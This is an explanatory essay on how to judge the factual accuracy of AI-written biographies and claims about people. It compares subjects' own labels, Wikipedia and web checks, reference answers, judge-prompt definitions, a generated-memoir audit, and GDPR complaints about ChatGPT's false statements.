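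Under both explanations, we should expect a vague model to score higher than a specific one. Dickson and Kelly describe an experiment by Harris and Greene in which people rated a vague profile as more accurate than a real one from a standard personality test. The participants weren't completely fooled, since they also rated the vague profile as less individual, but they noticed this difference because someone asked them about it directly.

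*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) partly tested this prediction on generated text. Participants saw two personality profiles of themselves, one from a conversation with a language model and the other from a 50-item questionnaire. On average, they rated the two equally accurate, at 4 out of 5. But the scores in the two profiles correlated at only 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait, and the average levels of agreeableness and extraversion differed. Some participants must have received noticeably different profiles, and the ratings don't show which was more accurate. The questionnaire can't serve as ground truth because it is also a self-report.

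In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) gave 18 regular ChatGPT users a list of inferences a model had made about them from their own chat histories. Most of the users found at least one inference uncomfortable, in some cases because they thought it was wrong or distorted. The inferences that users accepted are harder to interpret. To explain their method, Monteiro and colleagues give the example that someone who asked for help with a sick-leave email may feel pressure to work while ill. That is true of many employees, so a user's agreement would be poor evidence that the model had learned anything about that user in particular. Readers can't tell how specific the study's 215 inferences were without knowing how many would fit the other participants equally well.

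Forer's students also rated, out of five, how well the questionnaire revealed personality, and only one rating was below 4. The student who had accepted just five of the 13 statements gave it a 4. The overall ratings were even more generous than the item-by-item labels, which gives benchmark designers a good reason to split a text into claims before asking its subject about it.

### Welcome and unwelcome claims

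Vanity may influence how people judge texts about themselves. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested a similar effect in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* They told 238 people that an AI had predicted their future investing behaviour. The predictions were fictitious, and chance decided who got a favourable one. On a seven-point scale for validity, favourable predictions scored 5.10 for the reference group in the statistical model, and unfavourable ones scored 1.19 points lower, just under the middle of the scale. Dickson and Kelly report the same preference in nearly all the older studies that varied how favourable a profile was. They also report that people find a profile more accurate when the experimenter says it is "for you". A biography with the reader's name at the top is presented in the same way.

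Given these results, we would expect subjects to accept flattering falsehoods and reject unflattering truths, but none of the studies shows that a rejected statement was true. A cheerful general statement may also fit more people than a gloomy one, in which case the preference is partly accurate. Lee and colleagues used text about a future that nobody could check, which participants wrongly believed came from an AI.

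There is also evidence that people describe themselves fairly modestly. *Beyond Self-Reports* (2025) cites a comparison by Kim and colleagues of self-ratings with ratings by people who knew the same individuals, and the averages hardly differed. This is less reassuring because friends' ratings are also flattering. In Monteiro and colleagues' study, some users disliked an inference and wanted it hidden while agreeing that it was correct, so people don't automatically label an unwelcome truth "false". The bias towards self-flattery is probably real but moderate. It should be strongest for claims about ability, motives and blame, and weaker for facts such as the year of a doctorate, which hardly anyone has a reason to misstate.

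Subjects can make the opposite mistake with dates and titles, judging them too strictly. Oskelund knows that she published 37 papers, so she may be irritated by "about 40 papers" and mark this reasonable approximation as false, though a stranger would accept it. *Involvement of cortical midline structures in the processing of autobiographical information* gives slight support for this. In that small study, participants gave more clear-cut answers about themselves than about another person, and more clear-cut answers about facts than about traits. If subjects do penalize trivial errors harshly, they lower the scores of models that write many specific sentences. None of these experiments compared a subject's strictness with a stranger's on the same generated text.

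### Checking the subject's labels

An evaluator can mix in descriptions of someone else to test whether a subject accepts statements because they fit her specifically. Suppose Oskelund receives ten statements that a model wrote about her character and ten that it wrote about another soil chemist of her age, shuffled and without names. If she accepts eight of her own and seven of the other chemist's, the model's description contains very little that is specific to her, even though it scores 80%. In Forer's class the gap would have been zero, since everyone had the same sketch. The check doesn't work for career facts, because she will immediately recognise those that aren't hers, such as a job in Lisbon. A simpler version is to add the question "Would this be true of most people in your field?"

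She can guard against the text changing her memory by writing down her jobs, degrees and prizes before she reads it. Participants in the name-association study did this by typing in their true values before they saw GPT-4o's guesses. But a long biography will contain claims she didn't think to list, and a list can't correct a memory that was already false. To measure how strongly texts influence people, an evaluator could add a few false details to every biography, have a random half of the subjects write lists first, and compare how often each half accepts the false details. The evaluator would have good reason to tell all the subjects afterwards which details were false, because participants in Chan and colleagues' study still held false memories a week later.

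Those results also show that relabelling after a delay can miss false memories. The group that talked to the GPT-4 chatbot accepted almost the same share of the false details after a week as on the first day, so an evaluator who used the second round as a check would have found the labels stable. In the group with no misleading questions, false memories nearly doubled. Its members had met the false details only in the first memory test, and Chan and colleagues suggest that people later confused what they had seen with suggestions or with their own imagination. A subject who labels a biography twice may likewise find its false claims more familiar the second time. The direction of the changes is therefore worth recording, because careless slips should go both ways, while a drift from "false" to "true" suggests that the text influenced the subject.

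The evaluator also has to keep the original labels rather than rely on the subject's memory of them. Three weeks after his trick, Forer asked 32 of the students to write down from memory the mark they had given their sketch. Sixteen had given it a five, the top mark, and eight of those now remembered a lower one. Students who had given a five could only err downwards, but the other sixteen all remembered their marks correctly. Forer thought that embarrassment had changed the eight students' memories. Some may have been lying, since they knew by then that he had fooled them.

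The most direct check is to compare a sample of the labels with records. The evaluator should count the false claims that the subject accepted separately from the true ones that she rejected, because accepting flattering errors raises the score while pedantic rejections lower it, and the two could cancel out. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if 5% of a subject's labels were wrong, a random sample of 60 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of containing no mistakes. Records are also much more useful for checking degrees and jobs than worries, talents or reasons for leaving, so Oskelund could label every claim about her degrees and jobs correctly and still be wrong about why she resigned.

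## Labels from reference works, web search and reference answers

The usual alternative to asking the people described is to compare the text with written sources. Suppose a model writes of the invented chemist, "Oskelund took her doctorate in 2008. She won the Halden Prize a year later." The evaluator, or a program, then works through five steps:

1. Split the text into claims. Here there are two, one about the doctorate and one about the prize.
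2. Make each claim self-contained. "She won the Halden Prize a year later" becomes "Marit Oskelund won the Halden Prize in 2009".
3. Retrieve passages. A search program looks through the source, which may be an encyclopaedia or the whole web, and returns the few paragraphs that seem most relevant.
4. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
5. Count the supported claims and divide by the total.

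The checker in step 4 uses only what the search found. If the search misses the library's entry for Oskelund's thesis, even a perfect checker will mark her real doctorate as unsupported.

### Checking biographies against Wikipedia

Min and colleagues first ran the procedure with human annotators. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A machine split each biography into claims, one group of annotators corrected the split, and another group checked the claims against the English Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. The study is still useful for what it shows about the labels, although these systems are long obsolete.

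The annotators marked some claims "irrelevant" and did not check them. The published figures only add up if these claims count against the score. PerplexityAI often copied search results that had little to do with the person, and it would have scored about 85% if irrelevant claims were excluded. Its published score was therefore lower partly because it included irrelevant claims, not only because its claims lacked factual support.

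To find out what else had gone wrong, Min and colleagues took 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and sorted them by cause:

| Why the claim had the label "not supported" | Claims |
|---|---|
| A sentence in Wikipedia contradicts it | 13 |
| It clashes with the page as a whole, often because the page doesn't mention it | 7 |
| It is subjective | 5 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 3 |
| It has nothing to do with the person | 1 |
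| Wikipedia contradicts itself and is partly wrong | 1 |

Fewer than half of the claims contradict a particular sentence. For the seven in the second row, the evidence against the claim varies in strength. PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934), but her page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. That is fairly good evidence against the claim, since film pages usually list their casts. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities. His page doesn't mention this, but that is very weak evidence against the claim, because plenty of actors give to charity without anyone adding it to Wikipedia.

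The annotators' mistakes usually came from looking in only one place. For example, Wikipedia mentions Zamfir Arbore's work for the newspaper *Românul* on the newspaper's page but not on his.

Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model receives a claim along with passages from Wikipedia and labels the claim "True" or "False". When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's claims without the passages, the score was 82.1%, almost double the 42.5% from human checking. With the passages, it was 47.6%.

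Min and colleagues report an error rate below 2% for their automatic checker. This rate is the gap between the checker's average score and the annotators' average score, not the share of claims the checker labels wrongly. Wrong labels can cancel out. If a text has ten true claims and ten false ones, and a checker gets three of each wrong, 30% of its labels are wrong but the score is still 50%. Flipping a coin for every claim would have given InstructGPT 50%, which is 7.5 points from the human score and closer than one of the real checkers, which was off by 14.1 points.

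The figure of under 2% also depends on choosing the best checker for each system. The checker that came within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI. An evaluator with a new model and no human labels wouldn't know which checker to choose. Min and colleagues suggest running both and reporting how well they correlate. This is sensible, but the two checkers could still share a bias.

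The method is also less informative about obscure people. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often in training data to 16% for the rarest. Min and colleagues attribute the fall to the model's having less training data about these people. That probably explains most of it, but some of the fall may come from Wikipedia, because obscure people tend to have shorter articles, which omit more true facts.

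### Checking citations on the web

Most people have no Wikipedia article, and much specialist knowledge isn't in Wikipedia either. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, use the web as the source instead. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each followed by two further questions that a language model makes up. Outside programming, the model under test has to cite a source for each factual claim. An LLM judge then searches the web up to five times per claim, opens pages and PDFs, and picks out roughly 1,500 words of the most relevant text. It decides two things:

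- whether the cited work exists and matches the details in the citation
- whether that work supports the claim

If either answer is no, the claim counts as a hallucination. This is the wider sense of the word, since it includes true claims with faulty citations. The program that splits the text keeps only claims with a citation, so a false claim without one doesn't count against the model.

The best configuration that Fan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of 30.2%. On research questions, only 7% of its citations failed the first test, whether the cited paper exists, but 29.5% of its claims failed the second, whether the paper contains what the model attributed to it. Most of its failures therefore involved real papers, and checking only that the papers existed would have missed them.

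To validate the judge, two postgraduate students read the sources for more than 120 claims from ten answers, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 93.5% of the citations and 92.5% of the decisions about support. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97% of the citations and 87.9% of the support decisions. SAFE, an earlier checker that reads only the snippets on a search results page, scored 81.8% on support. In one case it rejected a correct claim about a physics review because the snippet omitted the relevant passage, which the judge found by opening the paper.

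If the judge and the students disagree on 12% of claims, their failure rates can differ by at most 12 points, and by less if the judge's mistakes partly cancel out. But the sample is small and covers only research questions. Fan and colleagues also had a person review 100 of the judge's decisions on legal claims. The reviewer agreed with 94% of the decisions about citations and 86% of those about support, but seeing the judge's verdict may have made them more likely to agree.

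Many of the disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected a citation for giving an article's pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. One student wanted the claim's terms to appear in the source, while the other accepted the same idea in different words. Min and colleagues assume that nobody can dispute whether a source supports a claim. The students' disagreements show that this assumption fails for research papers, though it may hold fairly well for birth dates.

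A failed search can also decide a label. In one legal answer, a model cited a real court decision. The judge found the decision online but rejected the citation because it couldn't confirm the volume and page numbers. A human annotator later found the citation to be correct. Under the judge's instructions, a citation it can't confirm counts as a hallucination, but a claim whose source won't open because the website is down doesn't. Two true claims can therefore get different labels for reasons unrelated to the model that wrote them.

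### Errors and contradictions in the source

The method also assumes that the source doesn't contradict itself. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*. Their program, CLAIRE, searches for any passage that contradicts a claim, whereas an ordinary checker can stop once it finds one that supports it. People then review what CLAIRE finds.

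The researchers drew 700 facts at random from a November 2024 copy of the English Wikipedia. CLAIRE flagged 44 as possibly contradicted, and people confirmed 23 of them. An estimated 3.3% of facts are therefore contradicted, plus or minus 1.7 points at 99% confidence. The true figure is probably higher, because nobody searched by hand for contradictions that CLAIRE had missed.

François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table elsewhere in Wikipedia wrongly dates the creation of the title to 1492. Annotators following their instructions would label the 1515 date as supported if they opened his article and as contradicted if they opened the table.

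Semnani and colleagues found the same problem in datasets that other researchers had built on Wikipedia:

| Facts or labels | Share that something else in Wikipedia contradicts |
|---|---|
| Random facts from Wikipedia | 3.3% |
| Answers in AmbigQA, a set of questions meant to have one right answer | 4.0% |
| Claims labelled "Supports" in FEVEROUS, a fact-checking dataset | 7.3% |

These figures are not label error rates. Half of the 3.3% would be wrong if every contradiction paired one right fact with one wrong one, but one wrong date can contradict several right ones, and some contradictions involve no mistake. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, 10.6% came from different definitions of a term. The method also misses errors that nothing else in Wikipedia contradicts, so it can't establish how much of Wikipedia is false. Biographies may be especially vulnerable, since 23% of the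 331 contradictions were between numbers that differed by one, often years.

A model can pick up such an error. In the study by Min and colleagues, PerplexityAI wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala several awards for a first-time director. Wikipedia contains the same claim in one sentence, but one of its tables correctly lists only one award. The annotators read the table and marked the claim as unsupported. If they had read only the sentence, they would have marked the copied error as supported.

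A source can also become outdated after it is written. A page that lists Oskelund as an employee of the Nordmark Institute became wrong when she left. Semnani and colleagues mention outdated text as one cause of contradictions, but they didn't measure how common it is. Like many evaluators, they used a frozen copy of Wikipedia so that others could repeat their checks. But the copy becomes more outdated over time, and a model will lose a point for correctly reporting a job change more recent than the copy.

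Adding a date to a claim helps keep its label accurate. "Oskelund worked at the Nordmark Institute in November 2024" stays true or false whatever she does next. Semnani and colleagues found that CLAIRE sometimes reported false contradictions because it compared undated facts from different periods. Correcting a source can also make a label obsolete. WikiContradict, an older dataset, collected contradictions that Wikipedia's editors had tagged, but many were gone by the time Semnani and colleagues looked.

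### Namesakes and copied sources

Suppose there is a second Marit Oskelund, a dentist born in 1961. A checker that finds the dentist's web page will mark the chemist's correct birth date as contradicted and a false claim that the chemist runs a dental clinic as supported. Semnani and colleagues report that every automatic system they tested frequently confused people or things with the same name. CLAIRE still made such errors, even though it has a step to tell them apart by collecting background on each and summarising the differences.

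Copying causes a different problem, because several sources may repeat a single original. Oskelund might write a biography for her employer's website, a conference might reprint it in its programme, and a journalist might take the year of her doctorate from there. A checker would then find three pages that agree on the year. If she had misremembered it, all three would be wrong but would still match her own label.

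A page can also contain claims copied from a language model. If someone publishes a generated biography of Oskelund that invents a prize, a later search may return that page as support for the same false claim. The risk is greatest for people with little public record, since one bad page may be most of what the search finds. Neither Min and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues measured how often their sources contained claims copied from the subject or a model, so the size of the problem is unknown.

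An evaluator can reduce the problem by tracing each fact to a record made for another purpose, such as the university's register of degrees. Checking a web page's age also helps, because a page from 2012 can't contain facts copied from ChatGPT, although it may well contain facts copied from Oskelund.

### Reference answers for little-known people

An evaluator can prepare a reference answer in advance and compare each model's output with it, rather than search again for every claim. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, did this for 4,685 people and things, many of them obscure, to measure how many of 36 models recognise each one. They call this measure NameRank.

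The reference answers came from records suited to each case: publication databases such as OpenAlex and Crossref for researchers, official competition results for medallists, pages on code-hosting sites for software projects, and encyclopaedia entries for well-known people. For people with none of these, the answers came from profiles compiled from the web. A check of a sample against original records led to few corrections. Most involved the years someone had spent at an institution, which can go out of date.

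Each question includes a short description to distinguish the person from namesakes, as in "Wei Zhang, who is a professor of mathematics at MIT working on PDEs". An LLM judge gives credit only if the response contains a specific, true fact about that person that nobody could guess from the description. It would give no credit for "Zhang has published on differential equations" or for a detailed biography of a different Wei Zhang.

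The judge may use its own knowledge to reject a claim, but may accept a claim only if it can verify it. For people the judge is unlikely to have information on, such as competition medallists, it may accept only facts from the reference answer or major, widely documented achievements. This prevents the judge from approving an invented detail because it sounds plausible.

Li and Shi tested the rule by asking models about people who didn't exist. The models "recognised" these people at most 2% of the time, so the judge rarely accepts an invention. But the test can't detect whether the judge rejects true claims, because there are no true facts about an invented person. If a model correctly recalled that a medallist had later taught at a certain school, and the school wasn't in the reference answer, the judge would probably have to refuse credit.

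On average, 12% of models recognised an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, compared with 40% for a working researcher. Li and Shi conclude that models learn about people through named works, such as papers and software, more than through medals. This is plausible, but a researcher's publications also give the judge more facts to match, which could explain some of the gap.

Recognition needs only one matching fact, so an incomplete reference answer often does no harm. A factuality score for a biography needs a label for every claim, and a reference answer of 100 to 200 words can't settle all of the thirty or forty claims in a typical generated biography. The evaluator has to decide how to treat the claims it leaves unsettled.

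### Absent from the reference, or false

Valjakka and colleagues studied this decision using 300 trivia and general-knowledge questions with very short reference answers. Three small models (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) answered every question, giving 900 answers. Each answer has a single label, 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't.

Write a for the answer, c for a claim in it and R for the reference. R ⊨ c means that R supports the claim, R ⊭ c that it doesn't, and R ⊨ ¬c that it contradicts the claim. In these symbols, the standards of support and factual correctness are:

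support: y(a, R) = 1 if some c in a has R ⊭ c, otherwise 0

factual correctness: y(a, R) = 1 if some c in a has R ⊨ ¬c, or is specific, checkable and false, otherwise 0

Suppose the question is when Marit Oskelund took her doctorate, and the reference answer is "2008":

| Answer | By support | By factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "2008." | 0 | 0 |
| "2008. She was born in 1979." | 1 | 0 |
| "2008, a year before she won the Halden Prize." | 1 | 1 |
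| "2011." | 1 | 1 |

Only the second answer gets different labels. Language models like to elaborate, so such answers are very common.

Human annotators labelled the answers for factual correctness. Valjakka and colleagues then had LLM judges label the same answers with different instructions. One prompt set the standard of support and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another set the standard of factual correctness and said explicitly that absence from the reference is not contradiction. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels as follows:

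| Answers written by | Kappa, support prompt | Good answers flagged | Kappa, correctness prompt | Good answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.306 | 110 | 0.779 | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.240 | 127 | 0.766 | 16 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.021 | 144 | 0.619 | 40 |

The human annotator found hallucinations in 153 of Mistral's 300 answers. Under the support prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297, so it agreed with the annotator on 52% of the answers. Kappa is almost zero because chance alone would have given 51% agreement. Under the correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the annotator on 81%.

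Both runs used GPT-5.4 with the same answers and human labels. Only the definition of a hallucination changed, so the difference in results doesn't reflect a change in the model's capability. When the reference is a single name or date, nearly every full sentence contains something the reference doesn't support, so GPT-5.4 may have applied the support definition almost perfectly when it flagged 297 answers. We don't know how well it did, because nobody labelled the answers by that definition. The kappa of 0.021 shows only that its labels can't replace the human labels, which followed a different definition.

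The correctness prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have helped by itself. Valjakka and colleagues tested this by writing a short and a structured version of each prompt. They used a smaller judge, GPT-5-mini, so applying the result to GPT-5.4 takes a modest leap:

| Definition in the prompt | Kappa, short version | Kappa, structured version |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.409 | 0.305 |
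| Factual correctness | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the definition made a large difference in both versions. Adding structure made little difference to the correctness prompt and made the support prompt worse.

A further experiment tested whether the additions triggered the false alarms by cutting 138 answers that two annotators had accepted down to the core answer. Under the support prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers but only 32 of the shortened ones. The additions therefore explain a good part of the false alarms, but not all of them.

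Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed, going from 0.693 to 0.706 on Mistral's answers. Valjakka and colleagues don't know why. The model seems to have tolerated true additions even when the prompt defined them as hallucinations. That brought its labels closer to the human ones, but an evaluator who wanted to measure support would count this tolerance as a fault.

Even with the right definition, the judge's capability matters. When Llama-3-8B judged Mistral's answers with the correctness prompt, it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations. Longer answers are harder for every judge. The three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Biographies are usually even longer, which is a good reason to judge them claim by claim.

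The human labels are imperfect too. One annotator labelled all 900 answers, and every comparison uses those labels. A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers, only to measure agreement. The two agreed on 271, with a kappa of 0.808. That is high, but they gave opposite labels to the other 29 answers. One of them must be wrong on each, so their error rates on the shared answers average at least 4.8%. Only the first annotator labelled the remaining 600 answers. When GPT-5.4 disagrees with the first annotator, the annotator may sometimes be wrong.

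The annotators could also check Wikipedia and the web when the reference answer didn't settle a claim, but nobody recorded how often they did. Their factual correctness labels therefore depend partly on the same kinds of source that Min and colleagues and Fan and colleagues used, with the same gaps and errors.

The correctness prompt works for trivia partly because a large model has learned a great deal of trivia in training. The judge can check an added detail only against the reference answer and what it learned in training, which probably didn't include Oskelund's birth date. The correctness prompt passes any detail the judge doesn't find false, so an invented birth date would probably pass, while her real one would fail under the support prompt. For a little-known person, the choice of definition can determine the label without anyone looking for evidence.

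An evaluator can avoid forcing a verdict by counting the unresolved claims separately. If the source makes no mistakes, the share of true claims lies between

supported ÷ all and (supported + unresolved) ÷ all

The library catalogue and the list of prizewinners support one of Oskelund's first five claims, contradict one and leave three unresolved, so between 20% and 80% of the five are true. Oskelund labelled 80% of them true, which is the top of that range, and the two records can't show whether she is right.

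## When the person and the record disagree

Marit Oskelund's labels never conflicted with the two records, but suppose the library catalogue dated her doctorate to 2009 and she insisted it was 2008. The evaluator can keep only one truth label for the claim, so they need a rule for which source takes priority.

Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, adopted such a rule for a text about herself. In the summer of 2025 she used several of OpenAI's models to draft a gift book with an entry for each day of a leap year. Each entry tells an anecdote from her life in the first person and draws a lesson from it. The models received a template, two sample entries with some facts about her, and a quotation for each day. As far as the surviving files show, nobody gave them her memoirs or any other record of her life.

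A year later, agents running on Claude checked the main scene of each entry against an archive. It held two memoirs, a ledger of anecdotes, about 353,000 words of her published writing and talks, and some smaller collections. Renze left out the book itself and her ChatGPT conversations, since they could not count as evidence for their own contents. The agents gave each day one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
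|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | The archive confirms the specific scene | 12 | 3.3% |
| Weak | A real person or setting, but an invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | Nothing in the archive to connect it to | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | The scene includes something false about her life | 19 | 5.2% |

Most of the verified scenes are either from her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee, or stories she had told in public for years. The contradicted scenes include a trip to Disney World "with the kids", though she has no children, and a first keynote speech in Antarctica.

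### What the 96.7% measures

Renze counts every day without a "verified" verdict as a verification failure. There are 354 of them, or 96.7%. She warns that this is not the share of false scenes, because a real event may have left no trace in the archive. If the archive and the verdicts contain no mistakes, the share of true scenes lies between

12 ÷ 366 ≈ 3.3% and (12 + 227 + 108) ÷ 366 ≈ 94.8%

This range is too wide to be much use, but we can narrow it by considering how the book was written. The models had very little information about Renze, so any detailed scene that matched her life would usually do so by coincidence. Most of the 335 weak and unverified scenes are therefore probably invented. This conclusion depends on what was in the prompt. If the models had read her diary, the same 335 verdicts might mean only that the archive held few records of her life.

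The agents also judged whole scenes, so an entry can describe her real employer and city and still get a "weak" verdict because of an invented conversation. If someone had split the entries into individual claims, many would have been true.

Renze was the obvious person to ask about the 335 scenes, since she was the subject and was available throughout. At a minute each, they would have taken her less than six hours. She ruled on only a few items that the audit treated as critical, so nearly all the labels came from an external source. She leaves a blind check by a human for future work.

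### When the subject overrules the archive

Under the audit's rule, a written confirmation from Renze takes precedence over any other finding. She records four such rulings but describes only three:

- **A car accident.** The question was whether it happened when she was 13 or in adulthood. The audit treats the adult accident as invented. An entry that sets the accident in her teens is verified, while three entries about an adult accident are contradicted.
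- **Medical treatment.** Some entries mentioned chemotherapy. Renze ruled that they had her treatment history wrong.
- **Education.** The audit had listed a false claim about her education that seemed to recur across the book. Renze confirmed that the claim was true, and this reversed the finding on the same day.

Three entries matched the education item, and none is among the 19 contradicted days. Counting all three as contradicted would have raised the total to 22 days, or 6.0%, so the ruling made little difference to the totals. It matters more as an example of how checking against an archive can go wrong. Renze doesn't explain why the auditor was wrong, so we can't tell whether a document was mistaken or the auditor treated a missing fact as a false one. One reversal in four rulings isn't an error rate, because the four weren't a random sample.

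A university could confirm a degree, and a hospital could confirm a course of treatment if she gave permission, so Renze goes too far in describing these as facts that only the subject could settle. Her word was the quickest evidence, and for a private matter she may well have preferred to give only that. But someone who doubted the ruling would have had other sources to check it against.

The archive is separate from the generated book, but it is also less independent than it looks because most of it comes from Renze. The audit's notes contain 333 mentions of a source, and 296 are of the two memoirs or the ledger of anecdotes. "Verified" therefore usually means that she has told the story before. If she misremembers an event, she will probably make the same mistake in her memoir and in her ruling. When the two disagree, the evaluator is mostly comparing what she says now with what she wrote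 earlier. The earlier version may be better for a date, since she was closer to the event, but if she has since corrected herself, the later one may be.

### A second set of verdicts

Because a language model assigned the original verdicts, Renze had two models from a different family each judge a random sample of 60 days. The first had already seen a few of the audit's results, and the second had seen none.

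| Agreement with the original audit | First re-rater | Second re-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Verified or not | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| All four verdicts | 63.3% | 81.7% |
| Kappa, all four verdicts | 0.387 | 0.573 |

A rater who marked every day "not verified" without reading anything would have achieved the same score as in the top row. The second re-rater did mark every day "not verified". The original audit had verified three days in the first sample and one in the second, and the re-raters upheld only one of those four verdicts. Renze acknowledges that high agreement is easy when hardly any days are verified, and that models can make the same mistakes. The re-rating supports her conclusion that the archive confirms very few scenes, but it gives little reason to trust the 12 verified verdicts individually.

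The raters disagreed most often about whether to label an entry "weak" or "unverified". One entry describes Renze working 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She certainly worked there, but the archive doesn't mention the hours. The original auditor labeled the entry unverified and both re-raters labeled it weak, because the instructions never defined how much of a real setting a scene needs.

The "contradicted" label was also unstable, although Renze treats the 5.2% as one of her firmer figures. In its 60 days, the first re-rater found six contradicted scenes and the audit found two, but only one scene was in both sets.

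Renze also repeated the experiment with newer models. With the original inputs, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 each wrote 60 entries, and none was verified. When GPT-5.4 also received excerpts from the archive, 10 of its 60 entries were verified. For each entry, the rater saw only a few passages found by a keyword search, so some of the other 50 may describe events recorded elsewhere in the archive.

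### Philip Roth and the secondary source

Wikipedia has nearly the opposite rule. Under the 2024 wording of its verifiability policy, editors can't add something they are sure is true until a reliable source has published it. The novelist Philip Roth ran into this requirement in 2012. Wikipedia's entry on his novel *The Human Stain*, about a black professor who passes as white, called it "allegedly inspired by the life of the writer Anatole Broyard", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Philip Roth encounters trouble editing his own Wikipedia page*. Broyard was a critic of mixed race who had identified as white. Roth replied that the idea came from something that had happened to a friend, a Princeton professor.

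When someone asked for a correction on Roth's behalf, a Wikipedia administrator agreed that an author is "the greatest authority on their own work" but asked for secondary sources, as Salon's *Philip Roth vs. Wikipedia* (2012) reported. Roth then published an open letter on *The New Yorker*'s website. Editors quickly amended the entry, according to The World (2016).

The letter contained the same testimony that Wikipedia had just turned down, but its publication in a well-known magazine gave editors a lasting way to confirm that the testimony was Roth's. The writer Cory Doctorow argued on Craphound (2012) that Wikipedia's editors couldn't know whether the person claiming to be Roth was Roth. Even if they satisfied themselves, editors ten years later couldn't repeat the check. For an evaluator, the published letter is evidence that the account came from Roth, but it isn't further evidence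 that his memory of writing the novel is accurate.

Some editors also thought the entry had been right all along. The Longest Now's *Open Letterer* (2012) quotes one who pointed out that the disputed passage was about the novel's reception and fairly reported a critic's view. Two different claims were in play:

- Critics have linked the novel to Broyard's life.
- Broyard's life inspired the novel.

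The critics' reviews settle the first claim, and Roth had no special authority over it. The second claim is about what Roth had in mind, which the critics could only guess. He was in a much better position to label it, though people can be wrong about their own motives. Drafts or letters from the time would have made his account stronger. Because the entry used the word "allegedly", readers had to work out which claim it was making. A program that splits text into claims could easily drop that word and send the wrong claim to be checked.

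Wikipedia does accept some statements that people publish about themselves, for example on a personal website. In the 2024 wording of Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, editors may use such a statement only if:

- it isn't unduly self-serving
- it makes no claims about other people
- it makes no claims about events that don't directly concern the subject
- there is no reasonable doubt that the subject wrote it
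- the article doesn't rely mainly on such statements

These conditions would also be a sensible first filter for a subject's truth labels. If Oskelund wrote on her website that she keeps bees, an editor could use it. "I am a generous mentor" would fail because it is self-serving, and "the director drove me out" because it accuses someone else. Roth's account might have failed too, since it involved Broyard and his friend. *Avoid self-descriptions*, a page of advice for Wikipedia's editors, is stricter. It tells editors to give a person's self-description no more weight than anyone else's description of them when independent sources report it.

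Wikipedia's rules also serve purposes other than accuracy. Editors may not take a living person's birth date from public records, because many people consider it private, but a civil register is among the best evidence an evaluator could have. If reliable published sources give different birth dates, editors must list them all rather than pick the most likely one. This works well in an encyclopaedia, but an evaluator who follows the same rule has to leave the claim unresolved, even when one of the dates is probably a typing error.

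### The right to a correction

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. The Austrian privacy group noyb has relied on these rules in two complaints about ChatGPT.

noyb filed the first complaint in April 2024 on behalf of its founder, the campaigner Max Schrems, after ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for him. According to Fortune (2024), the complaint states that Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date and was told this was impossible. OpenAI also didn't disclose where the date had come from. According to noyb's log of the case, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then decided that the case was not Austria's alone. The Irish Data Protection Commission passed it to a complaints unit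 in January 2025. noyb's list of its cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still had it as pending in late October 2026.

The second complaint is about a much worse falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who had committed no crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), ChatGPT described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons, tried to kill a third, and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. noyb complained to the Norwegian authority in March 2025 and asked it to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model. The Irish commission now leads this case too. In late November 2026 noyb listed it as pending, and the last entry in its log was from June 2025.

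Neither man would have much trouble proving his point. Schrems has a birth certificate, and Holmen could show that no court had convicted him. The delay comes from legal and procedural questions about what OpenAI has to do. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, Jansen (2026) asks whether an invented statement about a real person always counts as personal data. If it doesn't, the right to a correction doesn't apply.

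Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to show that it meets the accuracy requirement, but people who want a correction may have to provide evidence that the data is wrong. The EU's Court of Justice applied this in *Deldits* (2025), a case about a transgender man whom a Hungarian register listed as female. It held that the authorities could ask him for relevant and sufficient evidence, within reason, but could not require proof of surgery. A person can also ask an organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks a disputed fact.

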